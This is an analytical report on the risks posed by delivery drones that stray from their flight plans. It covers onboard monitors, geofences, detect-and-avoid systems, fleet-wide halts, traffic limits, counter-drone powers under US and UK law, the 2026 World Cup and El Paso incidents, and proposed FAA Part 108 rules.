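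The monitor has to act early. *Safety-Aware Pre-Flight Trajectory Planning for Urban UAVs with Contingency Plans* (Almozel, Adil and Feron, 2025) assumes that a delivery drone can accelerate at about 2 meters per second squared. Suppose such a drone is in the middle of a block 42.5 meters wide, the Denver average, when its controller sends it sideways at full acceleration. If the drone can brake only as hard as it accelerates, the monitor must take over within a little over three seconds, before the drone has covered half of the 21 meters to the edge.

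A monitor takes up no airspace, but a false alarm can leave a working drone hovering in the path of the traffic behind it. The monitor also needs its own source of data. At Pendleton, where an update gave two drones a false altitude, a monitor using the same altitude reading would also have registered a landing. The monitor protects others only if the operator installs it and no intruder can change it.

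### A geofence around the wrong place

A geofence is a boundary that the flight software won't let the drone cross, and a monitor can enforce it. It can stop a controller from taking a shortcut across the boundary. It can also stop an intruder from steering the drone out of its permitted area, provided the intruder can't redraw the boundary. Geofencing reduces the usable airspace because the drone needs room to stop inside the boundary. With the same braking, a drone flying straight at the boundary at 15 meters per second needs 56 meters.

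False satellite positions defeat a geofence. In 2025, navigation apps in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, often placed users in Port Sudan, about 300 kilometers away, and Almozel and colleagues report that this went on for months. A drone that accepted such a position would calculate that it was far outside its geofence, even though it had not moved. Software can reject a sudden jump of 300 kilometers as impossible, but the drone then has no satellite position. A false position that drifts by one meter per second is harder to reject. In a minute, it would take the drone 60 meters off its route while the computed position stayed inside the geofence.

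The drone therefore needs a second way to find its position. Besides inertial sensors and cameras, it could use mobile phone towers, estimating its distance from three of them by signal strength. Almozel and colleagues simulated flights over a university campus in Saudi Arabia with a planner that prefers routes within range of at least three towers. The share of each route with this coverage rose from 79.2% to 90.1%, while routes became less than 6% longer. The average stretch without coverage fell from 483 to 243 meters, or from 48 to 24 seconds at the simulation's top speed.

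The study measured coverage, not how accurately the drones would have known their positions. Signal strength is only a rough guide to distance, and when researchers simulated the same technique for locating a drone that reported false positions, the average error was 50 to 240 meters. That accuracy might get a drone close enough to recognize a landing site with a camera, but it wouldn't keep the drone inside a 42.5-meter block.

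### Detect and avoid between drones

Unlike the measures described so far, which act on the drone that might stray, detect and avoid acts on nearby drones. It can therefore help whatever the cause of the deviation, and whether or not the straying drone's operator has taken proper precautions.

The best-known system is ACAS X, which was developed for crewed aircraft and has a version for small drones called ACAS sXu. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains how it chooses a maneuver. Engineers divide all possible encounters into many cases, defined by quantities such as the difference in altitude and the time until the aircraft meet. They assign a large penalty to a collision and a small one to an unnecessary alert. A computer then works backward from the moment of collision and calculates the average penalty for each maneuver in every earlier case.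 In flight, the software looks up the cases that match its sensor data, weights them by how likely they are, and picks the maneuver with the lowest average penalty.

The calculation assumes that the other aircraft speeds up, slows down or turns at random, so it needs no flight plan. That assumption is wrong for a drone that someone is steering toward others. The standard for ACAS sXu also covers only drones of up to 55 pounds, according to *Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems* (Romani de Oliveira, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2023). Amazon's MK30 weighs about 83 pounds, so the standard doesn't cover it.

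Collision avoidance on airliners works much better when both aircraft take part. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X, cuts the risk of a midair collision about 8-fold if one aircraft carries it, and about 62-fold if both carry it and follow its instructions. According to *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022), international targets allow an equivalent system to leave 18% of the risk against an aircraft without one, but only 4% against an aircraft that has one. The paper also found that changing speed alone missed both targets, which is a bad sign for learned controllers that can only change speed.

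Tests between two small drones are rarer. *Demonstration and Validation of Remote ID Detect and Avoid*, a study for the FAA by Bagnall, Kriz and colleagues, simulated thousands of encounters in which a drone detected another only through its Remote ID broadcast and tried to stay 100 feet (30 meters) away. A near collision meant coming within about 15 meters horizontally and 5 meters vertically. The middle column below gives a separate calculation for two drones approaching head-on at 15 meters per second each.

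| Range at which the drone detects the other | Time before they meet | Near collisions that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 3 seconds | 35% |
| 150 m | 5 seconds | 13% |
| 200 m | 7 seconds | 4% |
| 300 m | 10 seconds | 0.5% |

These results are excellent at 200 meters and beyond, and a six-day flight test in Virginia showed that a prototype could work with real drones. But the simulation used the DAIDALUS algorithm because the team couldn't fully configure ACAS sXu. In their tests, ACAS sXu kept working for only two or three seconds without a new position report, while the gaps between Remote ID messages could last five seconds or more. The team filled the gaps by repeating the last known position for up to five seconds. A drone flying at 15 meters per second covers 75 meters in that time.

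Some of the transmitters left out the drone's heading or sent wrong altitudes and coordinates, although the FAA had accepted declarations of compliance for all of them. A drone's own transmitter also made it harder for the drone to receive other drones' signals. Bagnall and colleagues judged that Bluetooth's range would be adequate in suburbs and the countryside, but they didn't know enough about radio interference in cities to judge it there. They considered false broadcasts a very low risk. That seems optimistic for a system meant to cope with hostile drones, since a false position would send the avoiding drone the wrong way.

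If a drone that strays sends no data or false data, nearby drones need cameras or radar to detect it. In simulation, Amazon's sensors and the better of its avoidance maneuvers failed to prevent 3.5% of collisions, though the intruders were crewed aircraft, which are much easier to see than a drone.

### When several strays arrive together

In Amazon's avoidance maneuver, the drone follows a preprogrammed path for a few tens of seconds. Callari and colleagues see little benefit in changing the path midway, because a single encounter is over quickly. The fixed path is a greater limitation when a group of drones strays. If a second stray drone turns up ten seconds later, Amazon's drone will still be following the path meant to avoid the first.

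ACAS X accounts for several intruders by finding each possible maneuver's worst outcome across all of them, then picking the maneuver whose worst outcome is least bad. Katz and colleagues give the example of an aircraft with one intruder on its left and another just as close on its right. Turning either way is equally bad, so the system recommends no turn, which is sensible. But a drone surrounded by ten strays could run out of good choices. Neural networks that imitate such systems using less computation may do worse. In 2023, Romani de Oliveira and colleagues found no available network that could properly handle more than one intruder.

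Dodging other aircraft also uses up capacity. The same Boeing researchers simulated four aircraft crossing an area about 20 kilometers wide, in 122,416 different arrangements. With ACAS sXu and all aircraft at one altitude, they used 20.7% more fuel than on direct routes, and two still came within 2,000 feet (610 meters) of each other in 4.1% of the arrangements. Much of the trouble arose because each aircraft decided on its own when to return to its course and could fly straight into another conflict. With DAIDALUS, 1.6% of the arrangements ended with an aircraft still in the air after 1,000 seconds.

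Halving DAIDALUS's separation distance from 4,000 to 2,000 feet cut the extra fuel from 4.8% to 1.3%. Small drones must stay 2,000 feet from crewed aircraft, so passing one another would presumably take less extra fuel. Letting aircraft climb helped safety even more, reducing the share of arrangements in which they came within 4,000 feet of each other from 2.4% to about one in 100,000. Over a city, drones would have little room to climb if others were using the altitudes above.

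### Routes with somewhere to land

A drone that has lost a motor or has an unreliable position estimate should land quickly, so it helps to have a suitable site nearby. Almozel and colleagues' route-planning software accounts for this by treating every stretch of a route near an approved emergency landing site as shorter than it is, then looking for the shortest route overall. The more the software shortens these stretches, the farther the drone will detour to stay near a site.

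Without a discount, 10.7% of the average route was near a landing site. With a 90% discount, the share rose to 59.2%, and the average route grew from 2,274 to 2,980 meters, or 31%. This is a serious drawback in busy airspace, because if every flight lasts 31% longer, 31% more drones are in the air at any moment and about 72% more pairs could meet. The discount also draws traffic toward the same few sites, and the planner doesn't coordinate routes between drones.

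Even then, two-fifths of the route was out of reach of a site. A drone can sometimes fly on to one if it has enough charge. NASA's *Drone Contingency Management Model* simulated a fault that suddenly drained the battery:

| Charge left after the fault | Result on the first mission |
|---|---|
| 25% | No landings at unsuitable sites |
| 18% | 40% landed at unsuitable sites, half of these in occupied areas |
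| 0% | All crashed |

On another mission, which crossed a no-landing area, 40% of the drones came down in forbidden places even with 25% charge left. All these percentages are multiples of ten, so each case may have been run only about ten times. The results still show that one battery reserve won't suit every route.

NASA also had the drone pause and replan its route when another aircraft intruded. If the intruder was hard to avoid, the new route could lead into restricted airspace. Emergency planning helps a drone in trouble if nobody is misusing it, but it can cause a second deviation. It does not stop a drone whose operator or hijacker wants to keep flying.

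### Keeping a fault to part of the fleet

An operator can limit how many drones a software error reaches by releasing updates in stages. A few drones get the new version first, and the rest get it only if all goes well. With 125 Amazon drones in the air across the country, a 5% first stage would put about six at risk.

The Pendleton crashes are the best evidence for this measure, because one update brought down two test drones in four minutes. Amazon paused its experimental flights soon afterward to adjust the software, but it told Bloomberg that the crashes weren't the "primary reason", according to Claims Journal.

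A trial stage reveals only the faults that occur during it. If an error appears only in weather that occurs one day in 30, a one-week stage has about a 21% chance of including such a day. A 90-day stage has a 95% chance, but few operators would wait that long for an update, and they shouldn't if the update closes a security hole that attackers already know about. Staged releases require no extra airspace, but they don't help against satellite interference or an error in a map that both software versions use.

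Running different software across a fleet limits the damage from an error that gets through. Nuclear power stations face the same problem with their digital controls. According to *GURU*, the main concern about simultaneous failures there is a fault shared by identical copies, and the established defense is to use different designs. Suppose an operator flies 20 of the 100 drones over a district. By the pair calculation used for Denver, an error that diverts all 20 affects 36% of drone pairs. If only half of the 20 run the faulty version, it affects 19%.

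Flying two kinds of software in one fleet adds risk because separately trained controllers coordinate less well, as in the Frisco simulation. An independently written monitor on each drone is probably a better choice than two different controllers across the fleet, since it adds variety without changing how properly working drones behave toward one another.

Separate credentials limit how many drones an intruder can command, just as staged releases limit how many drones a software error can affect. If an operator splits 2,700 airborne drones into ten equal groups with different passwords and keys, someone who steals one set can command at most 270. The benefit disappears if all ten sets are stored on the same computer. Separating credentials is ordinary security practice and does not reduce capacity, but there is no measured record of it containing an attack on a delivery fleet.

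### When a halt does harm

An operator that notices several drones behaving abnormally will want to stop the whole fleet. The mildest way is to stop new launches and let drones already in the air finish their trips, which takes about 15 minutes for Amazon's longest flights. Amazon paused flights in early 2025 over a problem with dust and altitude sensors, which it says had never caused a safety event in service. The pause is good evidence that an operator can ground healthy drones as a precaution, but it isn't evidence about stopping drones in mid-flight.

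Ordering every drone to hover is risky because it would turn healthy drones into deviating ones. Each block in a flight plan has a latest exit time, so a hovering drone soon overstays and becomes nonconforming. The drones' suppliers would then have to redraw the blocks around them just as other operators were trying to replan. Hovering also drains the battery, and a small quadcopter that hovers for ten minutes might then need an emergency landing.

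Ordering a whole fleet to land moves the danger to the ground. If an operator's 20 drones were on direct routes like those on the Saudi campus, only about two would be near an approved landing site. If the routes were planned with the strongest preference for such sites, about 12 would be. Several drones might then descend onto the same site at the same time, through airspace that other companies' drones were using.

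In a better halt, the operator could stop all launches, let healthy drones finish their flights, and land only those with the faulty software, a few at a time. Landing 20 drones in groups of four, a minute apart, would take a little over four minutes. That is slow, since the second drone at Pendleton had already fallen by then, but the alternative is 20 unplanned landings at once.

An intruder or an angry employee who could issue the halt command could bring down the entire fleet, because each drone would obey a command that came through the proper channel. Requiring two people to approve a mass landing would reduce this risk, while one person could still be allowed to stop launches. The halt command also needs a channel separate from the main control system, so that an intruder who has taken over that system cannot block it. The command cannot stop a drone that has lost its radio link or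 obeys someone else, and forcing such a drone down requires a different kind of measure.

### Keeping other drones out of the way

Traffic services can close the airspace around a stray drone and move the closure as it flies, even though they can't steer the drone itself. This works whatever caused the deviation, because only the other drones have to obey. However, traffic services need to know where the stray drone is, and a closure based on a false position report may push other drones toward its actual position.

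In the opening example, a moving closure covers 0.3% of the district if a reliable new position arrives every 10 seconds, compared with 10% if one arrives only once a minute. But each time the closure moves, the affected flights may need new plans. Frequent updates save airspace but add work for the planning software, which already slows down when many plans change at once. Giving airborne drones priority in replanning would ease this.

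Limiting the number of drones in the district works even when nobody knows that a drone has strayed. At the busiest level in Denver, with four drones per square kilometer, the circle after 60 seconds would contain about ten other drones. With half as many in the air, it would contain five, but the number of deliveries would also halve. Cutting the delay from 60 to 42 seconds would have the same effect by halving the circle's area, without removing any flights, so faster detection is preferable where it is possible. Doubling the distance between drones in a corridor at the same speed would also halve the number that get through.

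Limits at crowded spots disrupt traffic much less than limits everywhere. In *Very-low-level U-space Conflict Detection and Resolution*, Badea, Morfin Veytia and colleagues tested a method in which the network publishes where conflicts are clustering and each drone decides whether to go around. In heavy traffic, this cut intrusions (drones coming closer than the set minimum) by up to 30%, while flights became less than 6% longer. The drones flew above streets that software had turned into a one-way network with several altitude layers. One-way traffic reduces conflicts because neighboring drones mostly fly in the same direction.

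In the Vienna simulations, traffic limits handled delays better than exact schedules, but drones still had to avoid one another in flight. Badea (2025), in *Conflict Detection and Resolution for Constrained Urban Airspace*, describes a cautious method in which software checks every street a nearby drone could take from its current position, and the drone farther from the junction stops if their paths might cross. Drones don't have to share their intended routes. Using the street layout improved safety substantially, and adding intended routes brought no critical improvement.

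Badea and colleagues' method should help with a drone that takes an unplanned turn, as long as the drone stays on the route network and reports its true position. It does not cover a drone that cuts across the rooftops, because it assumes that every aircraft cooperates. Uncooperative aircraft are left to a separate detect-and-avoid system. The altitude layers conflict with such a system, though, because a drone that climbs to avoid a stray enters the traffic above.

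### Spare routes and places to wait

When a stray drone blocks a corridor, the drones behind it need another route. In *Congestion-Aware Path Re-routing Strategy for Dense Urban Airspace*, Mohammed Abdul, Menon and Ghose (2024) propose letting drones switch to parallel routes on either side of the planned one without central coordination. Their software divides the airspace into square zones. When a drone reaches the center of a zone, it predicts where its neighbors will be a few steps later. If too many will be in the zone ahead, it moves to a parallel route and returns when the way is clear.

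The strategy is meant to handle rogue drones as well as ordinary congestion, because any drone in a zone counts toward the limit, whoever operates it. But a drone that reports a false position counts in the wrong zone, and one that reports no position counts only if others can sense it. The limit is also at least two drones per zone, so a rogue drone in an otherwise empty zone wouldn't trigger a detour.

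Parallel routes are useful only if they are unoccupied, and one spare route on each side would triple the width of every corridor. To avoid reserving that much space all day, Mohammed Abdul and colleagues use queuing theory to estimate how far the traffic will spread at a given level of demand. A traffic service can then reserve more space at busy times, although deviations are harder to plan for than regular demand such as dinner orders.

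Holding areas, where drones hover until a closure ends, need little room. Ten drones in a grid 50 meters apart take up about 0.025 square kilometers, a hundredth of the 60-second circle. But this packs them a hundred times as densely as the busiest traffic in Denver, and a stray drone that entered the group could hit any of them. Several small holding areas would be safer than one large one, and drones with little charge left should land instead of waiting.

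### Causes and measures

"Partly" in the table means the measure helps in some cases or only reduces the effect. The last column covers a drone that neither reports its true position nor obeys commands.

| Measure | Fault on one drone | False or lost satellite positions | Shared software or map error | Intrusion into fleet control | Operator who ignores the system | Works without the stray's cooperation |
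|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent monitor and geofence | Partly | Only with another position source | Partly | Only if the intruder can't change it | No | No |
| Navigation without satellites | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Detect and avoid on other drones | Yes | Only with cameras or radar | Yes | Partly | Partly | Only with cameras or radar |
| Routes near landing sites | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
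| Staged releases | No | No | Software only | Partly, for a malicious update | No | Yes, by limiting the number of strays |
| Varied software | No | Only if sensors differ too | Software only | Partly | No | Yes, by limiting the number of strays |
| Separate credentials | No | No | No | Partly | No | Yes, by limiting the number of strays |
| Fleet-wide halt | No | Partly | Partly | Only through a separate channel | No | Only by stopping further launches |
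| Moving keep-out zone | Yes | Only with independent tracking | Yes | Only with independent tracking | Only with independent tracking | Only with independent tracking |
| Density limits and wider spacing | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Spare routes and holding areas | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Only if others can locate the stray |

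## When should a deviating drone be forced down?

If a drone has left its flight plan and neither the aircraft nor its operator responds, the authorities can force it down or keep other traffic away until the drone's battery runs out. Over a city, forcing it down makes sense mainly when it is about to hit someone or something. Otherwise, forcing it down may do more harm than leaving it in the air, because most methods either drop the drone on whatever is underneath or disturb other drones nearby.

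A broken drone can look like a hostile one from the ground. The American rule for police, which CustomsMobile's *§ 124.1* (2026) reproduces, lists behavior that may point to a "credible threat", including breaking flight requirements, approaching a protected site and failing to respond to warnings. A parcel drone with a dead radio and a false satellite position could do all three during a normal delivery.

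### What each method does

| Method | Effect on the drone | Risk to people below | Risk to other drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming the control link | It may hover, land, turn back or carry on | Depends on what it does next | Drones on the same frequencies may lose their links |
| Jamming satellite navigation | It may land, drift or switch to other sensors | Unplanned landing or crash | Affects every drone in range that relies on satellites |
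| Taking over the control link | It lands where the police choose, if it accepts their commands | Low when it works | Usually small |
| Net or interceptor drone | The net tangles it, and it falls or hangs from the interceptor | A fall, unless something slows or carries it | The interceptor is one more aircraft to avoid |
| Projectile or laser | It breaks up or loses power | Falling debris and stray shots | A shot or beam that misses continues past the target |

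Taking over a drone's control link is the least forceful method, but it works only if the drone accepts commands from an unauthorized sender. If a delivery company secures its links properly, its drones should reject those commands, so the method is likely to work better on a cheap consumer drone than on a well-protected fleet.

Nets, projectiles and lasers can stop a drone that doesn't respond to commands, but the drone then falls. Ignoring air resistance, an Amazon MK30 that lost all power 60 meters up at cruising speed would fall for about three and a half seconds and land roughly 100 meters farther on. It would hit with about the energy of a small car at 30 kilometers an hour. The police could choose when to bring it down, but they could only roughly control where it landed. An interceptor able to lift the 38-kilogram drone could prevent the fall by carrying it away.

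### How jamming one drone can divert a dozen

Good Morning America reported that the measures available at the World Cup included jamming a drone so that it stops moving and comes down. That works on a drone programmed to stop and land when it loses its pilot's signal. A delivery drone usually has its route stored on board and can follow it without a signal. Depending on its settings, it may finish the trip despite the jamming, which would then only block the operator's own order to land.

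Jamming satellite navigation may not stop the deviating drone either, if it can navigate by camera and inertial sensors. Other drones in the area may lack these backups. In the busiest traffic simulated over Denver, a jammer with a range of one kilometer would reach about 12 other drones. If all of them relied on the jammed signal and left their flight plans, 13 of the district's 100 drones would be deviating instead of one. Using the same pair calculation as earlier, the share of drone pairs with at least one deviating member would rise from 2% to 24%.

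This is a pessimistic case. A jammer that covers only a 30-degree wedge would jam about one other drone on average, and some jammed drones would land safely. But jamming Bluetooth and Wi-Fi frequencies could also block Remote ID broadcasts, which nearby drones may need to avoid the deviating drone.

Jamming could also disrupt phones and other radio equipment. CTIA, the American wireless industry's trade association, has asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio, to start with a closely monitored pilot program for police jamming. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) reports that CTIA also wants police to notify affected license holders, coordinate with them or get their approval before using a jammer.

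### Who may do it

Until recently, only a few American federal agencies could lawfully bring down a drone. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains that federal laws against destroying aircraft, interfering with communications and breaking into computers limited what police could do. The Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security received an exemption in 2018 to protect designated sites.

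The SAFER SKIES Act, which became law in December 2025, widened those federal powers and extended similar ones to state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies. These agencies' powers expire at the end of 2031, according to the FCC. The agencies can't hand the job to a contractor, so a city could not hire a security company to bring down stray drones.

The detailed rule took effect on July 1, 2026. To bring down drones, an officer must normally pass a two-week residential course and use approved types of equipment. The officer's agency must tell the FAA within five minutes of activating a system meant to stop drones. By July 1, the FBI's training center had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies.

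The agency is also supposed to notify federal authorities 30 days before an operation, or as early as it can, according to Counsel Stack's *§ 124.9 Advance coordination, notification, and authorization*. This suits a stadium or a prison, but police can't predict when a parcel drone will go astray. In an emergency that threatens human life, they may act first and complete the notifications within two hours. They would still need a certified officer with the right equipment close by, because even Amazon's longest delivery flights last only about 15 minutes.

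Counsel Stack's *§ 124.3 Scope of authority and mitigation standards* sets a sensible standard for acting against a drone. Police must use the least disruptive method that will work and, if possible, warn the drone's pilot first. They may not take any action that, counting falling debris and disrupted communications, creates a greater risk to the public than the drone does. A superior can order the certified officer to hold off, but can't order the officer to act if the officer judges that these conditions are not met.

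Police must also make reasonable efforts to check that the drone is not a known authorized aircraft. The rule defines these as aircraft that are in the operation's plan, have been reported to the team, or are otherwise confirmed as lawful. The definition doesn't mention drone traffic services, although a live connection to them would be an obvious way to check. Even that might miss a lawful drone that has strayed from its planned route. If the police can't match the drone to a known flight and it meets the threat standard, they may proceed.

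Jamming needs radio permission as well. The FCC announced a blanket temporary authorization in a July 2 fact sheet, *Supporting State, Local, and Tribal Efforts to Counter Drone Threats*. It also declared that police acting under the new law would not violate the federal ban on deliberately interfering with licensed radio. The authorization lasts 180 days, so if it began that day, it expires around December 29 unless the FCC extends it. CTIA argues that the FCC had no power to exempt local police from the ban, because Congress had chosen not to exempt them.

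The European Union has no single equivalent of the American act. Its basic aviation law, Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, excludes police and military flying and lets member states make their own drone rules on public security. Who may bring down a drone therefore depends on the country.

In Britain, the Air Traffic Management and Unmanned Aircraft Act 2021 lets a police officer order the person controlling a drone to land it. This power is of little use if that person has lost control of the drone. The act also amended the Police Act 1997 so that senior officers can authorize interference with property or radio signals to deal with certain drone offenses. Without such authority, deliberately jamming a drone is normally an offense under the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006.

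### Seven hundred drones at the World Cup

The 2026 World Cup was the largest recent test of counter-drone work in the United States. The FAA set up nearly 250 temporary flight restrictions around stadiums, fan festivals, team hotels and training sites. Federal agencies seized more than 700 drones across the 11 American host cities, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts* (2026). Police1's *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup* reports that the FBI detected more than 1,600 drones trying to enter the restricted zones.

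Host states bought equipment ranging from nets to devices that take over a drone's radio link, according to FLYING. In Kansas City, local police had sensors and handheld jammers and worked alongside FBI teams. A week or two into the World Cup, the FBI had counted 22 drones in the city's restricted zones and 16 seizures, according to Small Wars Journal's *Counter-UAS Operations at the World Cup* (2026).

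Police can seize a drone without forcing it down, for example by confiscating it after its pilot lands it. Teams on the ground also intercepted drone users. The FBI's director said the agency and its partners "took down" over 700 drones, but the published totals don't separate the methods. Officials and companies disclosed little about how the defenses worked, according to FedScoop's *FBI, DHS emphasize no-drone zones as World Cup kicks off*. The figures therefore can't show how often police used jamming or what else the jamming disrupted.

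Policing drones at the World Cup was also easier than dealing with a stray delivery drone. Almost any unfamiliar drone inside a no-drone zone is breaking the rules, and its pilot is often close enough for an officer to reach on foot. A stray parcel drone over Phoenix could be surrounded by hundreds of lawful ones, and its operator might be supervising it from another city.

### The closure over El Paso

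Late on February 10, 2026, the FAA closed the airspace over El Paso, Texas. The closure was planned to last ten days, but the FAA lifted it within hours. Airlines canceled seven arrivals and seven departures, and some medical evacuation flights had to take other routes. *Pentagon let CBP use anti-drone laser before FAA closed El Paso airspace* (Kim, Finley and colleagues, 2026) reports two competing explanations. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the government had closed the airspace while stopping an incursion by Mexican cartel drones. Two anonymous sources said the Pentagon had let Customs and Border Protection use an anti-drone laser, and one said nobody had coordinated this with the FAA.

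Several news organizations gave similar accounts of the dispute. One source told ABC News that the object the laser shot down was a balloon (*FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute*, 2026). According to DW, the FAA and the Pentagon had planned to discuss the laser on February 20. But a senior official quoted by KEYT said the agencies had been discussing and practicing the operation for months and did not need the FAA's approval.

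A letter from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office, *Duckworth Demands Joint Investigation into Trump Administration's Failures* (2026), adds that the FAA said it never received the data it needed for a safety assessment. It also quotes the FAA's administrator telling a closed briefing that the operation "was not well coordinated". Duckworth opposes the administration, but the quotation fits the news reports. In June, a congressman was still asking for an official report (Lopez, 2026, *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport*).

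On February 26, the military used a laser on a "seemingly threatening" drone near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles from El Paso. The drone belonged to Customs and Border Protection, according to lawmakers cited in *US military uses laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say* (Funk and Toropin, 2026). The FAA closed more airspace. This mistake is more relevant to cities than the balloon incident. Two agencies of one government, working on the same border, failed to recognize a friendly drone, and it would be harder to tell apart the drones of a dozen competing companies.

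In April, the FAA and the Pentagon said a safety assessment had found that the laser posed no undue risk to passenger aircraft. That finding doesn't show whether an operator can reliably tell a lawful drone from a hostile one. By September, military officials were saying that the laser had brought down 11 drones in under two weeks and that drone flights near the border had fallen 75%, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%*. The timing suggests the laser is deterring flights, though the military is assessing its own weapon.

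### Wider powers, or more caution?

Security agencies want more people to be able to act against drones because federal teams can't be everywhere. The Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security made this case in their rule, citing more than 600 incursions at World Cup venues by June 20, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule*. State governors had also pressed for the change, and two of them complained in the National Governors Association's *Governors Applaud Congressional Action on Drone Threats* that federal law had made it harder for states to respond.

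Aviation bodies mostly accept the new powers but worry about how police will use them. *Counter-UAS and the ever-evolving low-altitude airspace* (Harrison, 2026) describes the concerns of VAI, which represents the helicopter industry. Action against a drone near a helicopter could endanger the helicopter, and police might mistake a lawful long-range drone for a threat. VAI wants a more objective definition of a credible threat and better protection for air ambulances and other emergency flights. The airport executives' association, AAAE (2026), wants the government to train more officers and explain how it tests that equipment won't disrupt airports.

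The security agencies are right that an armed drone could attack a crowd before a federal team arrives. But the concerns about identification are stronger after Fort Hancock, and they grow as more delivery companies start flying. Giving police live access to flight plans and independent tracking would probably do more good over a city than giving them more jammers.

### When it is safer to wait

Waiting doesn't remove the danger of a crash. A working drone may land itself when its charge runs low, but one with a serious fault may fall wherever it is. The case for waiting is that the drone may do little harm in the meantime, while forcing it down could cause harm immediately.

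A rough comparison shows when this holds. Suppose the final descent is equally dangerous either way, and let r be the chance per minute that the stray causes a serious accident while still flying. It has T minutes of charge left. Jamming would divert n other drones, each with a chance q of a serious accident. When these chances are small, waiting is safer if

rT < nq

Suppose the authorities have cleared the airspace around a deviating drone, leaving a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident per minute, and the drone can fly for another 15 minutes. The total risk of letting it fly is about 0.15%. If jamming diverts 12 drones and each then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident, the risk is about 1.2%, eight times as high. These probabilities are invented, and an authority would have to estimate the real ones.

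If the same drone is heading for a busy hospital helipad and the chance of an accident is 1 in 100 each minute, waiting carries a risk of about 14%, and the authorities should try to stop it. In clear airspace, waiting remains the safer choice for up to two hours in this example. CNA's small quadcopters would run out of battery and land or fall well before then, but its hybrid aircraft could stay up longer.

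The comparison also depends on knowing where the drone is. An MK30 with 15 minutes of charge could travel 27 kilometers, so the authorities would need independent tracking to keep the airspace around it clear and warn people below it.

Catching a stray drone with a net needn't divert any other drones, so the main question is where the stray would come down. If its path crosses a river or an empty rail yard, catching it there may be safer than letting it run out of charge over houses. Above a crowded street, it is usually better to let it pass, unless it is descending toward the people below.

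If ten drones stray, nets and lasers would have to stop them more or less one at a time, and each attempt could make a drone fall. If false satellite signals have diverted all ten, finding and switching off the transmitter could let them recover together.

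## What do the rules require of operators and traffic services?

No general American rule yet requires a delivery company to share its flight plans with competitors or to warn them when its drones go off course. Companies still fly under individual waivers and exemptions. Similarly, a traffic service supplier can serve these companies once it has a letter of acceptance from the FAA, but there is no certification process, according to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026). In its *USS NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix Template*, the FAA asks suppliers of conflict detection and conformance monitoring for a report from an accepted test program.

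In August 2025, the FAA and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) proposed general rules in two parts. Part 108 would cover drones that fly beyond visual line of sight and the companies that operate them. Part 146 would cover traffic services, whose suppliers the FAA calls automated data service providers.

The final Part 108 rule is late. An executive order called for it by February 2026, according to EAA (2025), which represents private pilots. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the FAA also missed Congress's deadline of December 7. On December 8, the rule was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, where it had been since July 10. Its text is not public, so the details below come from the proposal and may have changed.

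### Stricter duties over bigger crowds

Under the proposal, the FAA could quickly issue permits for smaller, lower-risk operations, while larger or riskier ones would need a certificate, which involves a thorough review. A delivery company with a permit could have up to 100 drones of at most 55 pounds each, according to Supply Chain Dive. With a certificate, it could fly drones of up to 110 pounds, often with no fixed limit on their number. Amazon's 83-pound MK30 would need a certificate.

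Duties also depend on how many people are nearby. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*, a training company's guide, describes five categories, each of which mostly adds to the one before:

| Category | People nearby | Main added requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No group of 10 or more within a mile | Stay 50 feet from bystanders |
| 2 | A group of 10 within a mile | No unlicensed radio links |
| 3 | A group of 25 within a mile | Strategic deconfliction |
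| 4 | A group of 100 within half a mile | An operating certificate |
| 5 | A group of 2,500 within half a mile | Automatic avoidance of aircraft that don't broadcast their position |

Delivery permits would cover areas up to Category 3, which includes suburbs. Operators would therefore have to compare flight plans in places like Wylie, where Flytrex and Wing already do.

These categories are based on the danger to people on the ground, not the danger of a midair collision. Ten companies with permits could fly 1,000 drones over the same suburbs without needing the safety management system that certificate holders must have, a formal process for finding hazards, reducing them and checking that the remedies work. The FAA could still consider the combined traffic, because it would have to approve each operator's area and approximate number of daily flights.

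The fleet limit restricts how many drones one company's mistake can divert. A mistake that diverted a tenth of a permit holder's fleet would affect at most ten drones, compared with 270 if it diverted a tenth of the 2,700 drones that Zipline might have in the air over Arizona.

### What companies would have to do

The FAA's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) describes strategic deconfliction and conformance monitoring as requirements for several categories of operation. A traffic service provider would need a certificate for the company and then an authorization for each service. It would have to show that its data exchanges are authenticated and that senders can't later deny their messages, as NASA had recommended. An operator could also act as its own provider, which is convenient for a large company but may leave it responsible for detecting when its own drones stray.

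The proposal moves away from having one pilot per aircraft. An operations supervisor would have final authority over the whole operation, and flight coordinators would watch the drones and step in if necessary. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, neither would need a pilot certificate, but both would need a security check. Coordinators would also need five hours' experience with the drone model. One coordinator could watch several drones, up to a number stated in the manufacturer's manual. That number is important when part of a fleet strays, because a coordinator who can handle one emergency among 20 drones may not be able to handle ten at once.

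*Hacker No Fly Zone* (2025), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the proposed cybersecurity duties. Operators and traffic service providers would need written policies for keeping intruders out, limiting each employee's access and responding to attacks. Operators would have to review their policies at least once a year. The proposal sets goals but lets the companies choose the methods, and the firm warns that this leaves "risky room for interpretation".

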